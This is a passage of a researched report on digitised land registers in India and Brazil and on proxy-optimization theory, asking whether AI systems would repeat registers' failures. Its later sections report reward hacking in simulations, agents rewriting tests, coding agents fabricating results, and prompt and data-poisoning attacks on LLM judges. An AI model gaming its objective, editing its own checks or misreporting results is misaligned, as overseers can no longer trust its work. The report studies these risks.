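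The People's Archive of Rural India followed three landowners in one district, including Gaddamidi Rajeshwari, who bought 1.28 acres in 2018. She had a title deed, but the land's survey number was missing from Dharani and nobody could add it by hand, so she could not get the state's ownership booklet. She and her husband kept growing cotton there, but estimated that they had missed about 40,000 rupees from Rythu Bandhu, Telangana's per-acre payment for farmland. In Kenya a missing entry could end a legal right, whereas Rajeshwari kept her deed and her field but lost the payments that depended on being in the database.

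The portal listed Mudavath Badya, who was 80, as "Badya Lambada", with the name of his community in place of his family name, and he received no Rythu Bandhu money. He asked for a correction in 2021 and was still waiting when the reporter met him. Rangayya, the third owner, had a correctly spelled name and had received the payment three times, but it stopped after his land went onto Dharani. The national government's farm program, which uses its own list, kept paying him. Officials could have treated the disagreement between the two databases as a warning, but no one could tell him the reason for it.

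Dharani also listed land that did not exist. Deccan Chronicle's *8-lakh acre gap found in land record, Dharani* compares Dharani with the *sethwar*, a land register based on a survey that ended in 1956. For certain districts, the old register showed 2.698 million acres and Dharani showed 3.280 million, over a fifth more. Officials had already deleted another 200,000 acres of duplicates. The newspaper attributes the excess to officials creating extra survey numbers under existing ones, until the areas of the subdivisions added up to more than the area of the original parcels.

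Rythu Bandhu paid by the acre, so the state could end up paying for land that existed only in the register. The newspaper puts the cost to the state across several farm programs at tens of billions of rupees, but does not explain how it reached that estimate. A simple database rule could have rejected any set of subdivisions whose total area exceeded that of the original plot. Such a rule checks whether the register is internally consistent, which is much easier than checking whether it is fair. It would not have caught Rajeshwari's missing number or the omission of a tenant, whom the schema was not designed to record.

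### From Dharani to Bhu Bharati

The Congress party promised to scrap Dharani before it won the 2023 state election. Dharani's replacement, Bhu Bharati, launched in April 2025 (The News Minute, *How is Bhu Bharati, Telangana’s new land records system, different from Dharani?*). The new law addressed complaints about Dharani by adding an appeal procedure and letting district and local officials resolve more kinds of dispute.

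By July 2026 the government was investigating both portals. *Bhu Bharati portal faces scrutiny as Telangana orders security overhaul* (Telangana Today, 2026) reports complaints that valuable plots had changed owners overnight, that someone had deliberately put legitimate private land on the prohibited list, and that the system had kept fees for services it never completed. These were allegations when the government appointed a committee to report within fifteen days. Officials told the revenue minister that the new portal was vulnerable because it used technology similar to Dharani's, and the minister ordered an entirely new system.

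Gadari Kishore, a politician from the party that built Dharani, alleged that Bhu Bharati was rejecting nearly 98 percent of applications and that most successful ones came from influential people. He also demanded that the government publish the number of applications and rejections, so his percentage should not be treated as a measurement. Even a confirmed high rate could mean either that officials were turning away valid claims or that many people were applying for land that was not theirs.

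Changing the software also did not correct the errors in the underlying records. Officials had loaded Dharani's data in 2016 from existing records, without field checks, and some of those records were based on surveys from the 1930s. An appeal procedure helps an owner who knows about a mistake and can prove it. A new field survey could find other mistakes, but surveyors would again have to decide whose claims to record.

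### Boundaries that a camera can see

In parts of north-eastern India, communities own land together and there are no conventional records of individual holdings, which is partly why farmers there have made less use of subsidized credit and crop insurance. An article in The Pioneer by the former agriculture secretary describes a remedy in which software identifies plot boundaries in satellite images, local authorities name the person who cultivates each plot, and the state then issues Farmer IDs. The article stresses that the resulting maps do not replace land records.

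Machine learning is most useful for drawing plots from images. *Application of Deep Learning for Delineation of Visible Cadastral Boundaries from Remote Sensing Imagery* (Crommelinck, Koeva and colleagues, 2019) tested one method on aerial and drone images from Kenya, Rwanda and Ethiopia. Software first divided an image along changes in colour and texture. A neural network, a program trained on examples, then estimated which of those lines were land boundaries, and a person chose among them. In the most favourable rural scenes, this took 38 percent less time per parcel than drawing the boundaries by hand.

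As the word "visible" in the title indicates, the method can detect only what a camera can record. A hedge, a wall or a change of crop shows up because it reflects light differently from its surroundings, but an agreement between two brothers does not show up at all. On parcel 417, the software might find the hedge around the field. It would find the brother's corner only if he had marked it or planted something different there, and it might then draw the wife's strip of beans as a separate plot. The herders' path might show as a worn track, but the picture would not show who may walk on it or in which months.

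Better cameras and better-trained models would reduce mistakes about the hedge, but they would not supply information that was never in the image. A model might learn that tracks between fields often carry a right of way, but that would be a guess based on other villages and would need checking with people in this one. In the north-east, the local authorities provide the missing knowledge, so the record will depend on whether they name one cultivator for land that several families use in turn.

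Surveyors for India's digital crop survey must still enter a plot to record what is growing there, and may meet whoever is farming it. IANS reports that officials expect the survey's data to improve satellite mapping and so reduce the need for these visits. Fewer visits would save money, but would also give tenants fewer chances to speak to someone from the government.

### Brazil's self-declared boundaries

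Brazil took the opposite approach and asked landholders to draw their own maps. Its 2012 Forest Code requires every rural property to join the Rural Environmental Registry (CAR, from its Portuguese initials). Landholders submit their property's boundaries and mark the forest, rivers and other areas that the law protects. The registry's purpose is environmental, and if a satellite detects illegal clearing, officials can look up who has declared that land. Self-declaration let the government build a national map without first sending surveyors to millions of properties.

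By law, an entry does not prove ownership. But it is an official document with a map and a name on it, and a landholder needs one to get rural credit. Someone occupying public forest therefore has a reason to register it and hope the entry will later support a claim to the land.

In *Lawless land in no man's land* (2020), Azevedo-Ramos, Moutinho and colleagues overlaid the registry's boundaries on 49.8 million hectares of public forest in the Brazilian Amazon that the government had not yet assigned to any use, such as a reserve or an indigenous territory. By 2018, people had registered 11.6 million hectares of this forest, or 23 percent, as private property. They had also cleared 2.6 million of the 49.8 million hectares by then.

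The overlap between two maps measures conflicting claims but doesn't establish who is in the right. Some of the overlapping entries may belong to families who have lived in the forest for decades and others to speculators who have never been there, yet their boundaries could look identical on the screen. The comparison also misses people who use the forest but never registered, and people whose territory the official map omits.

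In the registry's first decade, state agencies checked entries far more slowly than landholders submitted them. In 2021 the national government introduced automated analysis, which uses database rules to flag declarations that disagree with reference maps. These maps are made largely from satellite images, with the help of image analysis. The system can speed up environmental checks, such as whether a landholder has declared all the forest beside a river, but deciding whether the person had a right to the land requires evidence about history and occupation.

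India's registries mostly exclude people who lack an accepted document, whereas Brazil's admitted people without one. Under Brazil's design, the three missing brothers could have entered their own portions, but a stranger could also have entered all four portions.

### Counting the people whom software turns away

Administrators usually publish the number of people who used the system successfully. Kumar (2026) reports in the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia that 129,000 farmers in Jabalpur, one of Madhya Pradesh's pilot districts, had received 287,000 fertilizer tokens by 28 November. They had collected fertilizer on 211,000 of them. The remaining 76,000 could include some tokens still valid and others that expired because the farmer could not travel in time. A farmer like Damle, who waited for days without getting a token, would not have been counted in either total during those days.

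A high coverage rate can still leave out tenant farmers. Warwade said that nearly 90 percent of Madhya Pradesh's farmers were already on AgriStack. If that percentage counts only landowners as farmers, the state could reach 100 percent without registering any tenants. *Digitisation rush* (Ramachandran, 2026) argues that ownership, cultivation and eligibility for a benefit are separate questions, and calls on governments to publish unresolved errors and successful appeals alongside their enrolment totals.

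Press reports have the same weakness as the fieldwork on paper registers. Reporters found Damle, Rajeshwari and the farmers of Gadabapalam because something had gone wrong, and activists or local advisers sometimes led reporters to them. Press reports also tend to blame the register for failures that begin elsewhere. The News Minute cites an analysis by the research group LibTech India, which found that over 417,000 registered farmers in Andhra Pradesh never received an instalment of the national farm payment between 2018 and 2021. Bank rejections and state decisions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the missing money, and problems with Aadhaar for 8.4 percent.

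One large study in India did measure exclusion against a comparison group, although it concerned food rations, not land. For *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020) worked with the state of Jharkhand as it introduced fingerprint checks at ration shops. In a part of the state with 15 million beneficiaries, a lottery determined which areas got the checks first. A matching algorithm compared a customer's fingerprint with the Aadhaar database, and a rule then allowed or blocked the sale.

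The checks alone did not measurably reduce theft from the program. The average household received about as much food as before, though collecting it took slightly more time and travel. But the value of the food received fell by about 10 percent among the 23 percent of households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration record when the trial began. The average concealed this group's loss, just as another average had concealed the loss of Rwandan wives who had no marriage certificate. In both cases, officials could have identified the group in advance from a blank field.

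The government then used the new sales data to control supply. It calculated how much grain each shop should still have in stock and sent that much less the next month. Theft fell substantially, but legitimate customers also lost food, in part because dealers who had already sold the missing grain illegally now had less to give them. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that between 1.5 and 2 million people lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms. They attribute most of the harm to the way the government managed the transition, which suggests that the same checks could have excluded far fewer people if the government had introduced them more slowly and provided a working alternative for those who failed them.

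## What mathematical models say about leaving rights out of an objective

The software that India and Brazil have connected to their land records mostly applies fixed rules to one person or parcel at a time. A system told to raise the output of a district's registered land would instead search for any changes that raised the output figure. Computer scientists and philosophers have proved several results about how such a search affects things left out of its objective. The proofs apply to any optimizer, human or artificial, that meets their assumptions, so their relevance to land depends on whether those assumptions fit.

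### A model with omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world with *L* attributes, each of which people want more of. On parcel 417 the attributes might be the owner's grain, the wife's beans and the herders' grazing. A function *U* gives the true value of any combination, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

The attributes draw on the same scarce resources. A constraint function *C* measures how much a state of the world requires, and only states with *C* ≤ 0 are feasible. Because *C* rises with every attribute, more grain eventually means less of something else. Each attribute has a lower bound, or floor, which for grazing would naturally be zero.

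The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. The system then changes the world step by step until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. The model does not specify which route the system takes.

In their first theorem, they prove that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Suppose the herders still had some grazing in that state. Taking a little of it away would free some land or water, which the system could use to grow slightly more recorded grain. This would raise the proxy, which counts grain and ignores grazing, so the system would not yet have maximized it. The state can therefore be final only if there is no grazing left to take.

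This proof doesn't depend on how the system searches or weighs the attributes in its proxy. It also doesn't show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this state may even be the best one available, as it would be if grain were worth far more than grazing.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Let *r* be the value of the recorded uses of some land and *u* the value of the unrecorded uses. The true value is *r* + *u*, and the proxy is *r*. Neither *r* nor *u* can be negative, and because land and water are limited, *r*² + *u*² ≤ 100. The table shows one route the system could take starting from (6, 6).

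| Stage | Recorded uses, *r* | Unrecorded uses, *u* | True value, *r* + *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Idle resources now in use | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Further optimization | 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| Back to the starting value | 9.74 | 2.26 | 12 |
| Near the end | 9.9 | 1.41 | 11.31 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At the start some resources are idle, so the system can raise *r* to 8 without reducing *u*. After that, each further gain in *r* reduces *u* by a growing amount. At (8, 6), a small gain in recorded use reduces unrecorded use by 1.33 times as much. At (9.9, 1.41), it reduces it by about seven times as much. The system continues as long as *r* can rise, so it must end at (10, 0). The best feasible state is (7.07, 7.07), which has a value of 14.14.

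An official who audited the proxy at the end would find it perfectly accurate. At the start, *r* accounted for only half of the true value, but at (10, 0) it accounts for all of it because no unrecorded use remains. Scott attributed the same effect to cadastral maps. This effect means an audit of a register can give its best result when all unrecorded uses have been lost.

Whether the system does harm overall depends on where it starts. If it started at (4, 4), worth 8, it would gain 2 by reaching the same end state. The result would also change if a law set a floor that kept *u* at 5 or more. The system would then stop at (8.66, 5), worth 13.66, which is better than the original 12. Section 30 of Kenya's 1963 Act set a floor of this kind for rights of way. The objective would not need to include the herders' path, but somebody would have to notice if the path were blocked.

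Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell applied the same form of constraint to their recommendation service, whose four attributes are revenue, well-being, engagement quality and content diversity. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the total eventually fell below its starting value.

### How far an omitted attribute can fall

Their second theorem gives a condition for unlimited harm. However low a level of true value one picks, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually push true value to that level or below, provided that the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds if and only if, for every choice of minimum value, the set of all states that satisfy *C* ≤ 0 and have at least that value, ignoring the floors, is *compact*. Compact means, roughly, that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the minimum.

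Diminishing returns help produce this condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra value it brings per unit of the scarce resource it uses. The condition holds if, as each attribute grows, its sensitivity never increases and tends to zero, and if some technical requirements are also met. Extra grain then becomes worth less and less, while the grazing given up for it keeps its value.

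The harm in the worked example is limited because unrecorded uses cannot fall below zero. Suppose instead that *u* is the herders' net income, which can become a debt, and that the constraint is 2^*r* + 2^*u* ≤ 20. If *u* has a floor of zero, maximizing *r* gives a total value of about 4.25. With a floor of −5 the total is −0.68, and with a floor of −10 it is −5.68. Recorded use can never exceed 4.32 however much the herders lose, so further debt lowers the total by almost the same amount.

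That constraint comes from the philosopher Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), which raises two objections to the second theorem. One is that the floor may prevent a bad outcome, because the theorem describes what would happen if floors were low enough, and they may not be. In Neth's example with a floor of zero, a system that starts at (2, 2), worth 4, ends slightly better off at 4.25.

Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes many reasonable ways of valuing the world. The condition fails whenever no state can be worth less than some minimum, because every state then meets that minimum, including states in which an attribute falls forever. But maximizing a proxy can do harm even when the possible loss is limited. He shows this by squeezing the values in his example into the range between 0 and 1 without changing their order. The best state and the state that the proxy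 leads to stay the same, but the condition no longer holds.

Both objections matter for land. A herder who has lost the stubble and the path has no rights left to lose in that field. The consequences for his family may go much further, but the second theorem, unlike the first, would apply only if the value assigned to those consequences had no lower limit.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then cannot reach the best state, because it pushes every omitted attribute to its floor. *Actual Balance*, a stronger condition, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current state. Maximizing the proxy must then lead to a state worse than today's.

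In the worked example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state includes 7.07 of unrecorded use. Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting point. No state without unrecorded use is worth more than 10, so Actual Balance holds if the starting point is (6, 6), which is worth 12, but fails if it is (4, 4), which is worth 8.

Neth compares the omitted attributes to people who were absent when others divided up some resources. Under Minimal Balance, a good bargain would still have left them something. His conditions also require less measurement than compactness does. We can apply Actual Balance to a village without putting a value on a day's grazing. We only need to judge that the village would be worse off than it is now if it had no grazing at all, however much grain it grew.

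He also describes a case in which leaving something out of the objective does no harm. Suppose two uses compete one for one, the recorded use is worth twice as much as the other, and neither has diminishing returns. A system that maximizes the recorded use then reaches the best state. Market reformers believe something close to this about titled land, and their view is consistent with the mathematics, provided that the recorded use remains the more valuable one until nothing else is left.

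Planners who are able to find and maximize the true value can use Neth's model to decide when doing so is worthwhile. The loss from using the proxy is the difference in true value between the best state and the one the proxy leads to. In the worked example, that loss is 14.14 minus 10, or 4.14, so identifying the unrecorded uses and weighing them properly is worthwhile if the resources required are worth less than 4.14. A planner who compared the end state only with a start at (4, 4) would see a gain of 2 and might never look for the further 4.14 that was possible.

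### Proxies that include everything

An objective that includes every right can still lead to a bad outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. Their result concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where raising any attribute means lowering another. If people place little value on a state on that frontier, there is a proxy that rises with every attribute and still leads to that state.

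In the worked example, suppose an agency records the herders' grazing but gives it one-ninth the weight of recorded crops. It would then maximize 9*r* + *u*, which leads to about (9.94, 1.10), worth 11.04. That is better than 10 but still below the starting value of 12. Kenya's 1963 Act similarly reduced recorded rights of occupation to yearly tenancies.

Cross and colleagues also ask how accurate a proxy must be to rule out the worst outcome. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if optimizing it hard enough always brings true value down to its minimum. In a world with a finite number of states, none of them perfect, a proxy that is wrong about only one state can be catastrophic, because it may give the worst state the top score. In their example, a system controls two railway switches, giving four possible states. Its values match human values for three of them, but it gives its highest score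 to the fourth, in which the trains collide.

The requirement is looser if some states are perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of those as well as one bad state. If 50 states out of 1,000 were perfect, it would have to be wrong about at least 51. In a continuous world, however, Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic proxy would pass even if testers sampled states and required it to be almost always very close to the true value, no matter how strict they were. They add a spike to the proxy at the worst state, so narrow that random sampling almost never lands on it. An optimizer still finds the spike because it is the proxy's highest point.

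These theorems show that a catastrophic proxy exists, but not how likely one is. Cross and colleagues call their spike unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely people are to produce each proxy, which their model does not include. For land, some of this information is available from history, because registers have repeatedly left out the same kinds of claim, such as those of tenants, wives and seasonal users. The usual error therefore affects a broad and predictable group of people, unlike the narrow spike in the model.

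In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) treat the proxy as a message from the designer and calculate the minimum information it must carry to keep a very capable optimizer above a chosen safety threshold. The minimum is *D*/*p*, where *p* is the highest chance a capable system has of bringing about any particular outcome it tries for, and *D* measures how far the threshold lies above the results of optimizing an arbitrary objective. The message must identify a great many safe outcomes because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

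With invented values of 0.5 for the threshold, 0.01 for the baseline for arbitrary objectives and one in a million for *p*, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers. In their example of a coding system, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. How alarming the theorem is depends on how rare safe outcomes are.

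Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. This assumption doesn't hold for land, where an official who learns that herders use the stubble in one village has good reason to ask about it in the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, but still assume that the groups are independent of one another. They also prove that if the optimization is mild enough, some proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point, as the move from (6, 6) to (8, 6) did.

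### Mistakes in the measure

In the models of omission, the proxy is exact about whatever it covers. In another group of results, the measure is the true goal plus an error, and someone selects whatever scores highest on it. The outcome depends partly on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Very large errors almost never occur if the tail is *light*, as in a bell curve, but if it is *heavy*, they are uncommon yet frequent enough to dominate the extremes.

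Suppose 10,000 parcels yield between 1 and 4 tonnes of grain per hectare. For ten random parcels, a clerk has entered 0.9 hectares as 0.09, so their recorded yields are ten times too high. If an agency rewards the 1,000 parcels with the highest recorded yields, it will pick 990 good parcels and the ten mistakes. If it rewards only the top ten, it will pick only the mistakes, whose true yields are no better than average.

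Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that the error is independent of the true goal and let the required score rise without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of the selected options falls back to its level before selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average true value also rises without limit.

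*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In its model, a goal with values between 0 and 1 improves at first. It then levels off if the errors in the measure follow an exponential distribution, but falls back to its original average if they follow a power law, which has a heavy tail.

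El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how selective one can be when errors are heavy-tailed. If a measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting fewer than about the top 49 percent may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Selection can be much stricter when errors are normally distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot locate in advance the point where further optimization becomes counterproductive.

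All of this depends heavily on whether the error is independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which it is not. True values follow a bell curve around zero, and the measure is exact for unusually good or bad options but has a wide spread of errors for ordinary ones. Although these errors average zero and have light tails, an extremely high score almost always belongs to an ordinary option with a large positive error, because options whose true value is that high are much rarer. As the required score rises, the average true value of the selected options returns to zero.

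Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study an error that tends to be largest where the true goal is smallest. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. In one version, raising the required score to ten times the smallest possible error leaves the goal at about 0.01, while a lighter tail leaves it at about 0.001. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, they find that dependence between the two does not prevent the goal from rising. The weight of the tail is therefore a poor guide unless one also knows where the errors fall.

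The worked example illustrates the same point for land. The proxy *r* differs from the true value *r* + *u* by *u*, which never exceeds 10. This error has no heavy tail, but maximizing the proxy from (6, 6) still ends in a loss because the constraint makes *u* fall as *r* rises. The tail results describe choices among fixed options, whereas a system that fences fields and diverts water also changes the options.

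El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that such feedback can produce heavy tails. They simulated a service whose recommendations gradually shift what its user wants, and used a measure that underestimated this effect but had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Out of 100,000 versions of the service, the one that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539.

### A search for vacant land

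A register can be accurate overall and still mislead most people who search it for one kind of parcel. In another invented case, a district's register lists 100 of its 1,000 parcels as vacant, but people are using 80 of those 100, perhaps for grazing or as fallow. The other 920 entries are correct.

| | Parcels | Wrong entries | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole register | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
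| Parcels that a search for vacant land selects | 100 | 80 | 80% |

An inspector who checked 50 parcels at random would expect to find four mistakes and might reasonably approve the register. Among 50 parcels listed as vacant, the inspector would expect to find 40. The search picks out errors already in the register because wrongly listing used land as vacant makes it eligible.

The register is still informative in this case. Only 20 of the 1,000 parcels are truly vacant, so a random choice would find vacant land 2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the search. If a ministry had already decided to lease out 100 parcels, using the register would reduce the expected number in use from 98 to 80. But a ministry that knew almost all the land was in use might not offer 100 parcels, or might send someone to look first. In that case, most of the harm comes from treating a "vacant"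 entry as certain.

Colonial governments that classed pasture as unowned, and American officials who sold tribal land as surplus, made this kind of choice, though they often had other reasons for wanting the land. An automated search would make the same selection faster. Correcting the rest of the register would not help, since the other 900 entries are already perfect. The cheapest improvement would be to visit the 100 parcels before leasing any of them.

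### How well the assumptions fit land

The assumption of scarcity fits a second crop, which competes with the herders for the field, but not a loan for the owner's roof, which doesn't use the field. The first theorem also requires every omitted attribute to compete with something in the proxy, but sometimes the omitted use helps the recorded one. If the cattle's manure raises the next harvest by more than a second crop would add, a system that maximizes recorded grain will keep some cattle on the field even though it assigns no value to the herders.

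The theorems also describe a system that optimizes to the limit, and Neth notes that they don't indicate how long this takes. Few states have come close to the limit, partly because people resisted, as French landowners and some Russian villagers did. Such resistance in effect sets a minimum level of protection for rights that no law requires. Software that recommends and finances changes on thousands of parcels might get closer to the limit, though experiments with AI systems are better evidence of how they behave.

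Nobody in these models lies or competes for advantage, so the models leave out elite capture and speculative claims like those in Brazil's registry. They also assume that more of every attribute is better. But some unwritten claims burden other people, such as a chief's power to demand unpaid labour, and reducing those to the minimum could be an improvement.

The model fits land registration worst where it assumes a single function for true value. Neth acknowledges that when attributes stand for the well-being of different people, the model assumes somebody has already solved the problem of comparing them. In land disputes, people are fighting about that comparison. The move from (4, 4) to (10, 0) raises the total from 8 to 10, so the model counts it as a gain, but the people with unrecorded uses have lost everything they had. If their uses count double, perhaps because they are poorer, the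 total falls from 12 to 10, so the same change is a loss. The owner of parcel 417 and the herders could accept every theorem and still disagree about which calculation to use.

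## Whether AI systems would repeat the failures of land registration

The theorems about omitted attributes describe where a search ends if it runs long enough, while experiments show what trained systems do along the way. In a simulation, researchers can train a system on one score and use a second score, kept out of training, to measure the goal they care about. A land ministry has no such second score, because nobody keeps track of how much grazing is lost.

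### Training on one score and measuring another

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, ran such experiments with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. Each task started from a reasonable way of behaving, such as a standard model of how people drive, under which the proxy and the true goal tended to rise and fall together. The researchers then trained a system to raise the proxy. The table gives the median true score from five runs after each kind of training. Higher scores are better, and scores in different rows are not comparable.

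| Task | Proxy | Starting behaviour | Proxy alone | Proxy, with a penalty for unusual situations | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | Average speed, in place of total commuting time | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | A score that omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | A score that puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
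| Language model | A small scoring model, in place of a larger one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not run |

In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers and learned to block the highway's on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway then moved freely, so average speed rose, while drivers on the ramps could wait forever. Average speed had been a sensible measure until then because human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp permanently. The pandemic simulation is closer to a land register because its proxy completely omits a factor that the true goal includes.

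A penalty for situations that were rare under the starting behaviour prevented the damage, and all four systems finished better than they began. A planner might copy this by penalizing changes to the way villagers already use their land. On parcel 417, that would protect the herders only if the data on current use included cattle grazing on the stubble. A penalty calculated from register rows would not change if the cattle disappeared. The table also makes the penalty look more effective than it would probably be in practice, because it uses the penalty strength that gave the best true score, and a ministry could not observe that score.

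These tasks came from earlier research on proxies that fail, so the results don't show how often proxies fail. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated a frequency for small artificial worlds such as grids and branching trees. They drew a true goal at random, blended it with another random goal to make a proxy, and optimized the proxy increasingly hard. The true score rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This figure is not an estimate for registers, because the proxies were blends with nothing deliberately left out.

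Gao and colleagues (2023) ran the standard early experiment with language models. According to Karwowski and colleagues, Gao's team trained a proxy scorer on ratings from a "gold standard" scorer and then optimized a language model against the proxy. Quality, as measured by the gold standard, rose and then declined, and the decline was less steep when the proxy scorer was larger or had more training data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the gold standard was itself a model, so the measured curves do not transfer directly to code review or other everyday work.

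The survey by Wang and colleagues covers newer studies. Khalaf and colleagues found the same rise and fall in systems that, without further training, write several answers and submit the one with the highest score. They showed that this pattern is unavoidable for a broad class of such methods. Wolf and colleagues repeatedly retrained the scorer on fresh human judgments, which slowed the decline, but each round helped less than the last. The closest parallel to land registration in the survey is work on strong models trained by weaker supervisors. The strong model can look well behaved on the qualities its supervisor can judge while getting worse on the others.

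Many recent experiments are about gaming instead. After Taylor and colleagues trained models on harmless examples of exploiting a score, the models also exploited scores in unfamiliar settings. An audit cited in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* found fabricated or invalid results in 8 of 10 research tasks given to coding agents. *CheatBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents try to get around the honest work that an assignment calls for. Software that fences parcel 417 to raise recorded output would pass such a test, because it would be doing what its operators asked.

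### AI systems that read land records

Tests of AI systems on real land records have mostly measured whether the systems can read them. Bangladesh records land ownership in handwritten registers, where each *khatian* lists a holding's owners, their shares and their plots. *KhatianDoc* (Hasan, Ratul and colleagues, September 2026) tested six models, mostly small or older ones, on 107 of these records. On 118 of the 300 questions, including all those about fractional shares, no model answered correctly.

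Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) overcame this difficulty in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* by training a small model on about 130,000 pages for government use. On villages not in its training data, it scored 95 percent on index pages and 97 percent on full records, against 79 and 81 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the best commercial model they tried. Staff who checked the model's drafts worked about three times faster than staff who typed from scratch, and made no more mistakes. A tool like this might have helped the four brothers in Andhra Pradesh, whose paper title listed all of them but was copied incorrectly.

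Munim and colleagues scored the model against transcriptions that clerks had typed earlier. A perfect score therefore means that the model's output matches what the clerk copied from a surveyor's record, which nobody checked with the village. The model's confidence, which determines how carefully staff check each page, has the same limit because it measures only how well the model read the handwriting. Just over half of the index pages qualified for a quick check, and 99.3 percent of those were entirely correct. But the model can still read a page with complete confidence when the surveyor left a sharecropper out of it.

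A comparison from the United States has the same limit. In DataTrace's *AI Alone is Not Enough for Reliable Title Search Automation* (2026), an AI working only from public records could not search 16 of 200 residential files. In 40.8 percent of the rest, it missed at least one significant matter, such as a debt secured on the house. DataTrace has a conflict of interest because it sells the remedy it recommends, a *title plant*, which is an index of all the recorded events that affect a property (Commercial Observer, *AI-Searched Public Records Alone Insufficient for Title Decision-Making*). DataTrace checked the AI's results against searches supported by that product, so a claim that appears in no record could not count as a miss.

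None of these systems decided who could use a piece of land. The argument that an AI system would repeat the harms of registration therefore relies on experiments on other subjects and on a history that involved no AI.

### Five failures and their counterparts

This report uses the term *inheritance argument* for the view that an AI system whose objective is defined over a register will inherit the register's failures. The argument combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

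| Failure on land | Counterpart in an AI system | When it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: the register has no entry for the herders | The objective has no term for something people value | The score covers only recorded fields, and the omitted use competes with them |
| Legal force: acting on the record makes it true | The system's output changes the world, and later data confirm it | Someone with authority or money acts on the output |
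| Capture: better-placed people edit the record | People, or the system itself, alter what it reads or how it is scored | Those who gain can change its data or its scorer |
| Decay: the record names the dead | Training data or a scorer no longer match the world | Changes occur that nobody has a reason to report |
| Missing correction: the excluded cannot make an error visible | Mistakes produce no signal | Feedback comes only from people already in the data |

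The evidence that AI systems would repeat a failure of land registration is strongest for omission, which both the theorems and the simulations support. Applying results from a simulated pandemic to a village is still an analogy, because none of the experiments gave a system a real land register and measured the effect on unrecorded uses such as grazing. The analogy would not hold if the system's objective included things the register leaves out, or if a rule protected unrecorded uses regardless of the effect on the score.

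The comparison between land registration and AI systems is weakest on legal force. Kenya's courts evicted the Esiroyo sons based on a register entry, but a statute gave the entry that effect, and the 2012 Act would have given the sons a better argument against the same entry. Feeding the register to a computer does not give its output the same legal force. Even ordinary land records vary in how much force they have. A DataTrace white paper released through Business Wire describes American public records as a system of notice, which shows buyers what documents exist without confirming that they are valid. In Bangladesh, a second staff member must approve every record that the model drafts.

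A system can still change the land to match its record without a court. If a bank finances the fence and the second crop on parcel 417, satellite images will show a continuously cultivated field, and a model trained on those images will have no evidence that anyone ever grazed animals there. Scott thought cadastral maps changed land in the same way, but through law rather than lending. The mechanism is plausible for AI, but no case involving land has been documented yet.

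There is direct evidence that AI systems can be captured too. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which carefully worded text steers a language model acting as a judge, and others in which a little doctored training data biases its later verdicts. A claimant with a good lawyer might learn which phrases sway a model, much as a Kikuyu guardian learned to reach the committee first. Unlike a paper register, an AI system might also falsify the records itself. Agents that must pass a software test can sometimes rewrite the test, and a system with permission to update a register might similarly raise recorded output by editing the records. In Telangana, people had to enter the nonexistent acres by hand. This risk is much smaller if the system cannot write to the data that determine its score.

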